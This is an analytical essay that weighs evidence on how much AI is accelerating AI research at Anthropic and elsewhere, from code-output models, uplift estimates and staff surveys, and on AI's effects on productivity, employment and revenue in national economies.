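When AI speeds up coding, AI research speeds up by less, because researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half takes as long as before, so the same work goes at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from the company itself, where staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

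Computing power is another constraint. Testing an idea often means training a model, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten the training. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* said the main constraint on faster progress was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

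### Kwa's model

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the increase would mean for research if the new lines were as good as the old ones. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

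Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa calls this researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast.

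Research also needs computing power, so Kwa gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, as Tadepalli did. With compute unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. The weights come from Ryan Greenblatt, who explains them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt considers labor weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.1 times. He also estimates that better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. On that basis, making research 1.8 times as fast would make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

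Kwa's formula allows an uplift of 2.8, above the twofold limit from Amdahl's law, because it lets extra code substitute for other work. For example, a researcher who can't decide which of ten designs is best can have an agent build and test all ten. Without this substitution, researchers could at most double their other work by giving up coding time, and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code as evidence against such a strict limit. A skeptic could instead accept the limit and conclude that most of the extra code is useless.

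Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At 0, neither can replace the other, and substitution gets easier as σ rises. Kwa found that σ hardly affects his result.

| σ | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
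| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In all three rows, researchers produce eight times as much code. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time to that other work, so coding must become enormously faster for output to rise eightfold. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The large speedup is worth about as much as the small one because extra code is less useful when it substitutes poorly for other work.

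The result is much more sensitive to β. If coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa is quite uncertain about β and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

### What the extra lines are worth

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa compared the work of ten developers in METR's 2025 trial with and without AI, and found that their changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by his rough central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and the figure still rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters.

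Much of the new code may also be of little value, because AI helps most with easy, low-stakes programming. When Kwa changed the model so that AI sped up important code much less, the uplift dropped to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa still assumed in that version that researchers divide their time sensibly. People at METR have used AI to redo a whole project's statistics for a single sanity check, and some researchers may write more code because it has become fun. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down, so researchers could easily misjudge which uses are worth their time.

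Even modest versions of these problems, taken together, lower the estimated speedup. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. Anthropic would then have about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would mean an uplift of only 1.6 and make research about 1.3 times as fast.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. He points out that his model counts only AI's help with coding, and that a 1.3-fold speed-up in the rest of the job would raise an uplift of 2.8 to 3.2. That is a fair reply, but Rush's assumptions are no less reasonable than Kwa's. Until Anthropic publishes information about the quality of its code, the eightfold figure supports an uplift of about 1.5 to 3.

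### From 8 times to 45 times

TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports Anthropic's next disclosure, that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa had compared the earlier figure with the average for 2021 to 2024. The different baseline should matter little, because output per engineer was flat over those years. A change in whose code or which code is counted could matter more. The multiple had risen from 5.8 to 8 in the previous quarter, then rose to 45 in one step.

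Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 6.7 and research about 2.8 times as fast, but this result is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as the result for 8. The earlier result was stable only because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, the increase in code output at which the effects of σ almost cancel.

| σ | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code | Share of time spent coding, at 45 times |
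|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% |

The top and bottom rows both require unusual working days, so if the extra lines of code are as good as the old ones, the true figure is probably between the two.

TecStudio also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. If the share was close to 90% throughout the quarter, the remaining tenth was about 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code probably didn't write that much by hand. Anthropic had explained earlier that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include automatically generated ones, so the total presumably includes a lot of code that neither a person nor Claude wrote in the usual sense.

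A high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence of higher productivity. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

Line counts still show that agents produce much more code than they used to, and that Anthropic finds the code useful enough to keep. But they are now a poor measure of research. A better method would be to take samples of old and new code, have an AI delete every line the programs don't need, and compare what is left. This still wouldn't measure whether anyone needed the programs.

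### Cotra's calculation

Cotra runs the calculation in the other direction, starting with METR's November estimate and working out how much AI must be helping researchers. Her argument has four steps:

1. The overall pace has doubled, and AI is the main reason.
2. Larger training runs provide part of that progress, and they haven't sped up. Better algorithms must therefore be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure about the first step.
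3. Finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If only labor has had a boost, it must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the uplift has to be higher still, maybe about 10 times.

A tenfold uplift adds much more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. She calls the number very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold uplift from internal models.

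The weakest assumption is that only labor was boosted. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. The table shows how much that extra compute would matter. It uses Greenblatt's estimate that algorithms provide two-thirds of progress, weights labor and compute equally, and leaves out Cotra's fourth step.

| Rise in overall pace | Uplift needed if experiment compute grew as before | Uplift needed if it reached twice that level |
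|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 16 | 8 |

The three rows cover the range that METR considered plausible. Squaring magnifies any error in the pace, and doubling the compute for experiments halves the uplift. In the least favorable case, AI hardly helped. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore a reasonable guess if her assumptions hold, but the published evidence is also compatible with an uplift of 2 or 3.

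The 45-fold rise in code gives Cotra's figure only limited support. Kwa's formula converts that rise to an uplift of 6.7, so an uplift of 10 would also require AI to make researchers' other work about 2.2 times as fast. That is plausible, since models also analyze data and write up results. But Kwa and Cotra use the same kind of formula, and an error in it could bias both estimates in the same direction.

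### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt put it at about 1.55 times and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether the answers describe the speed of the work or its value, and the two differed considerably in METR's survey.

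Anthropic said at the time that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which means an uplift of around 40 if it was referring to the poll result. Greenblatt calculated that about 5.3 would be enough. By November, staff were reporting an uplift of about 12, and METR thought the pace had roughly doubled. If both figures are approximately right, Anthropic's estimate was far too high.

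A separate survey had a more serious purpose. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It relied mainly on their answers when it concluded that the model couldn't automate research. In May 2026, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to several parts of the survey:

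- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% looked the same as one who thought it was zero.
- The survey's opening explained that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave a different answer from "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, which could have made them feel pressure to change their minds.

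METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Most of these flaws would have made Opus 4.6 look less capable than it was, whereas skeptics usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do. Staff surveys can therefore err in either direction, depending on the question and on what the company wants to establish. Because of its own trial, METR already doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all.

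### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic tried a measure that doesn't depend on staff estimates. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI itself performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company put the share Claude led at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, still with human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution given how readily an AI judge passed poor work on the Remote Labor Index.

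Claude's share of the work is also hard to convert into a research speedup. If people led as much research as before and Claude's 26% was additional, total output would be about 1.35 times as high. The gain would be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people led, and smaller if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Still, the rise in Claude's share from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only types code.

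How much further the share can rise depends partly on judgment. Claude is already very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Mythos Preview sped up a small training program 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model used as a judge, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

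The researcher had chosen badly at those moments. At 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Such a model could catch many of a researcher's mistakes, but it would make research worse if it also replaced the researcher's good decisions.

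## Effects on firms and national economies

Few companies resemble Anthropic, and skeptics often point instead to the wider economy, where the AI100 panel found no effect from AI. That finding is easier to interpret once we know what an effect would look like.

If AI made workers much more productive, output per hour would grow faster. Employment would shrink, or grow more slowly, in jobs whose tasks AI can do, unless lower prices brought in enough new customers to make up for it. Companies that used AI well would earn higher profits until competitors copied them. Investment in chips, data centers and software would rise before any of this, because companies have to buy the tools before they can use them. High investment therefore shows that companies expect to gain from AI, but it is weak evidence that they already have.

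A valuable technology can also have too small an effect to notice in national productivity figures. If AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that make up a tenth of all paid work, output per hour gets a one-time rise of about 2%. If companies take four years to achieve that, it adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, but US productivity growth already varies by more than that for other reasons.

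### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Transformation Tracker tracks 12 US statistics for signs of an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. Three of the statistics come from a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus concluded that such a change was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 seven of the 12 showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The table shows the grades after the July 1 update, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

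| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| No evidence | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share of the value of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |

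Capital's share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. It would approach 100% if machines did nearly all the work.

The lab grades each indicator by simulating the values it might have taken since 2019 if nothing had changed. A reading higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. About 2.4 of 12 indicators would get one of those grades by chance alone, so six is more than expected.

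But the two strong grades are poor evidence that AI changed anything. The lab compares each series with its 2010 level, not with a continuation of its old trend, so a series that keeps rising as before will eventually get a strong grade. Both of these series were already rising long before ChatGPT. The lab chose this method deliberately because it wants persistent trends to count, which is reasonable for judging how far the economy has moved.

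People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer them higher real interest rates before the growth arrives. Real rates are high but within their historical range, so bond investors apparently don't expect explosive growth. They could be wrong, and government borrowing also affects rates.

### US productivity

The latest official figures show strong US productivity growth. According to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up on December 8 from 3.6%. An annualized rate is the growth over a full year at the quarter's pace, so the actual rise in the quarter was about 1.2%.

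Growth over whole years is less volatile. The table combines annual figures from CME Group, a later revision in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and the two estimates for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Earlier figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | – |
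| 2024 | 3.0% | – |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Growth was fastest in 2024, before coding agents were very useful. It has been slower since, even though AI has improved greatly and many more firms have started using it. If AI were the main influence on growth, one would expect growth to have risen after 2024.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, read the data more hopefully in February 2026. In a *Financial Times* article, he estimated 2025 growth at about 2.7%, which The Decoder notes is nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He argued that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The official figure was lower, at 2.1%, which is 0.7 points above the average instead of 1.3. Fortune (2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson's view with that of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who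 quipped that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok also found no sign of AI in profit margins or earnings forecasts at large US companies outside the "Magnificent 7" technology giants.

Data revisions don't always favor the skeptics. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked from mid-2024 onwards and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Any claim about a single quarter's productivity depends partly on how accurately the government counted hours.

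Even a perfect measurement of a year's productivity growth wouldn't show what caused it. An economist at Oxford Economics told Marketplace that hours worked have grown slowly in 2026 because hiring is weak and the labor force is hardly expanding (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026). The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low. Losing these workers raises average output per hour even if no one becomes more productive. Suppose 90 workers produce $100 an hour each and ten produce $40, for an average of $94. If two of the ten leave, the average rises to $95.10, a gain of 1.2%.

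The same article cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data center counts as output whether or not the AI it runs proves useful.

Economists try to separate better tools from better methods with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the US had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labor productivity but only 21% based on TFP.

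Abdelrahman and Foerster then ran the same model on data that stopped in 1997, when the computer boom was under way. The result was similar. Both probabilities rose, and the one based on labor productivity was higher. Mixed data are therefore consistent with either the start of a boom or a temporary blip.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster. AI use accounted for about 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries. That could mean AI raises productivity, or that fast-growing industries such as software adopt it sooner. But AI use explained less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution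 rose more than that of the information sector, which uses far more AI.

### What companies report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so their answers mostly predate the agents that became popular in early 2026.

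The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Even if they are right, a gain that small might not show up clearly in national statistics.

The US Census Bureau's business survey found similar effects on jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms had added staff because of AI, 2.0% had cut staff and 95.7% had seen no change. About 18% of firms in that survey used AI, compared with 69% in the executive survey. The Census question covers only the previous two weeks, and the two surveys probably also reach different kinds of firms.

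Much of this use is superficial. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms mainly buy subscriptions. An article published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports that the productivity gains executives credit to AI are larger than those implied by their own figures for revenue and staff. For example, an executive might say that AI made workers 2% more productive but raised revenue by only 0.5% with the same number of workers. The article attributes the gap to delays and to better quality that hasn't yet raised revenue. Wishful thinking could also explain it, since METR's 2025 trial showed that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time.

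The best-known statistic about AI in business, that 95% of corporate AI pilots had failed to earn a return, is also one of the most weakly supported. The press widely repeated it from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The report relied on three nonrandom samples: people interviewed at 52 organizations, 153 business leaders surveyed at conferences, and about 300 publicly announced projects.

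The 95% failure figure also depends on the denominator. About 60% of organizations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had a tool in successful use, so a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% never ran one. Success also required a marked effect on productivity or profit, which a pilot may not have had time to produce. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the sort of solution the publication recommended. The figure is weak evidence about what AI can do.

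A larger survey, reported by De Lima, Johnston and Malin of S&P Global, had less dramatic but still disappointing results. Companies judged 46% of the AI projects they had launched in the past year to be on track to pay for themselves within 12 months, and 37% to be live and delivering value.

### Danish records

Denmark's government records pay and employment for nearly every worker. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked those records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer support. In the 2025 version of their study, chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time.

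The 2026 version is less reassuring about young workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has weakened in Denmark much as it has in the US, but the changes at individual firms are unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, we would expect it to be worse at firms that encouraged AI use.

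In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used similar records and did find an effect. They compared employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at non-adopters had. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others.

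Encouraging employees to use a chatbot is different from adopting AI in a firm's operations, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. Bonin's team also had to assume that adopters would otherwise have continued on their earlier trend, and a small firm that adopted AI after a burst of hiring might have slowed down anyway. Still, a general slowdown is a poor explanation for an effect concentrated in the occupations where AI should matter most. The firms employ too few people for these changes to affect national employment.

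### Young workers and freelancers

The US evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab followed 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had been shrinking by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and growing by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap was smaller for workers of all ages, whose employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

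Over nearly three and a half years, that decline adds up to about 12%, but only 7.4% of the workers in the sample were that young. Even if all of them had been in exposed jobs, total employment would have fallen by less than 1%, so a severe change for one group can go unnoticed in national figures.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline in employment. Employment fell more in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI than in those where they work alongside it, which is consistent with AI causing the decline. But the lab also cites a study that attributes the decline to remote work, which is common in the same jobs, and another in which some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab find no link between exposure to AI and total employment.

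Freelance markets react faster because clients can stop buying immediately. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, which found that demand for easily automated work, such as writing, fell by 21% relative to manual work after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that, according to Upwork's own data, AI is replacing simple, repetitive jobs on the platform while creating demand for AI-related ones. Upwork benefits if freelancers believe that AI is creating this demand.

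AI can take away a good deal of work from a market without being able to do most of what is left, so a 21% drop in 2023 is consistent with the best agent completing only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index two years later. That index mostly contains large multimedia projects. A client who needs a 300-word product description can write it with a chatbot and never post the job.

### Revenue

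AI companies' revenue is the economic figure that has changed most. Todd calls it his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Part of this apparent acceleration comes from combining the revenue of companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The table shows how the total grows when a large company and a small one each grow at a steady rate.

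| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company growing 3.5-fold | 10 | 35 | 122.5 | 429 |
| Company growing 10-fold | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Growth in the total | – | 4.1-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.4-fold |

Combined revenue growth accelerates even though neither company's own growth does. Todd made the same point and expected combined growth to slow if Anthropic ran out of market share to win and its growth rate fell to OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth did speed up for a while, with revenue tripling in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that this could last because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers.

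Revenue shows that customers want the product, but not that they profit from it, since companies may be paying to experiment. Still, growth like this is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless at work, because companies can easily cancel a subscription.

### Why gains might be missing from the data

The most common response to statistics showing little effect from AI is that adoption takes time. Companies need to retrain people, connect AI to their own data and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Some obstacles may be growing. In the survey that De Lima and colleagues describe, the share of respondents who completely trust outside companies' AI models fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026, although the models got much better over that period.

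If AI's gains are only delayed, firms that adopted it early and thoroughly should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. If they still show no gain after several years, delay is the wrong explanation. The Danish central bank's study gives the delay explanation some support, because small early adopters seem to need fewer new staff. Humlum and Vestergaard's results count against it, though they mostly concern chatbots, and encouraging people to use a chatbot is hardly thorough adoption.

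Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a more precise version of the argument in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A new general-purpose technology requires investment in things that national accounts mostly miss, such as redesigned processes and trained staff. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work but not what it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, they count the extra output but not the processes and skills that helped produce it, so measured productivity is too high.

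A firm with 100 workers might produce $10 million a year. If it moves five of them to reorganizing its work around AI, measured output drops to $9.5 million while total hours stay the same. The firm appears 5% less productive, although it has built something worth perhaps $500,000. The next year, all 100 return to their usual jobs and produce $11 million using the new system. Measured productivity rises nearly 16% from the year before, but the true gain over the original level is 10%.

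Unless it specifies when gains should appear, the J-curve can explain weak productivity as a sign that firms are still investing and strong productivity as a sign that they are benefiting from earlier investment. Brynjolfsson's claim that the benefits have begun to appear is better because it will be proved wrong if productivity growth drifts back towards 1.4% over the next few years while AI spending stays high.

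The theory also implies that firms are making large hidden investments, which researchers could look for in training hours, consultants' fees and staff time. The finding by Baslandze and colleagues that most firms just buy subscriptions fits this poorly. A firm that hasn't reorganized has built no hidden asset, so the theory predicts no later gains for it until it starts reorganizing.

Some gains may never appear in economic statistics. If a chatbot gives someone good free advice about a rash or a tax form, GDP doesn't rise, and it may fall if the person would otherwise have paid a professional. Nordhaus included growth in such unmeasured benefits among his original signs of an economic singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this sign out of the tracker for now because nobody publishes regular estimates.

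One could test whether AI provides large benefits that GDP misses by asking people each year how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month. Small or flat answers would count against large hidden benefits. The growth of these benefits matters more than their size, because GDP already missed much of the value people got from search engines and online maps. The argument that GDP misses AI's benefits is also weaker for companies than for households, because a firm that gets more done with AI should in time sell more, spend less or charge less, all of which show up in the accounts.

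### What a quiet economy implies about AI research

All of this is evidence about how much people use AI and what they gain from it. It bears on the pace of AI research only if several further assumptions hold:

1. AI that could greatly speed up AI research would also be useful in most other jobs.
2. Other companies would adopt it about as fast as AI laboratories do.
3. The effect would be large enough to see in national data.

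The first is doubtful because models have improved most at work that software can check, which includes much of AI research. The second is also doubtful because staff at AI labs can use a new model months before anyone else.

An intelligence explosion could be well under way without being detectable in national productivity statistics if the speed-up were still confined to AI laboratories. If 10,000 researchers each began to do the work of ten, they would add the equivalent of 90,000 people to a US workforce of roughly 160 million, or about 0.06%. Even if each researcher's work were worth five times the average worker's, the addition would be about 0.3%, which is the size of the December revision to a single quarter's productivity.

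Conversely, a boom in national productivity would not show that AI research was speeding up, because companies could get years of growth from existing models.

The lack of large economic changes so far is stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon transform everything at once. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by a given year is also predicting changes in output, wages and interest rates, and the tracker is a fair test of that prediction.

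It could also affect research through funding. If businesses decide that AI isn't worth its price, the laboratories will have to slow their spending on chips and experiments, and Naam's argument implies that progress would then slow too. This would be happening now only if customers were cutting back, but Todd's most recent figures show their spending growing faster than ever.
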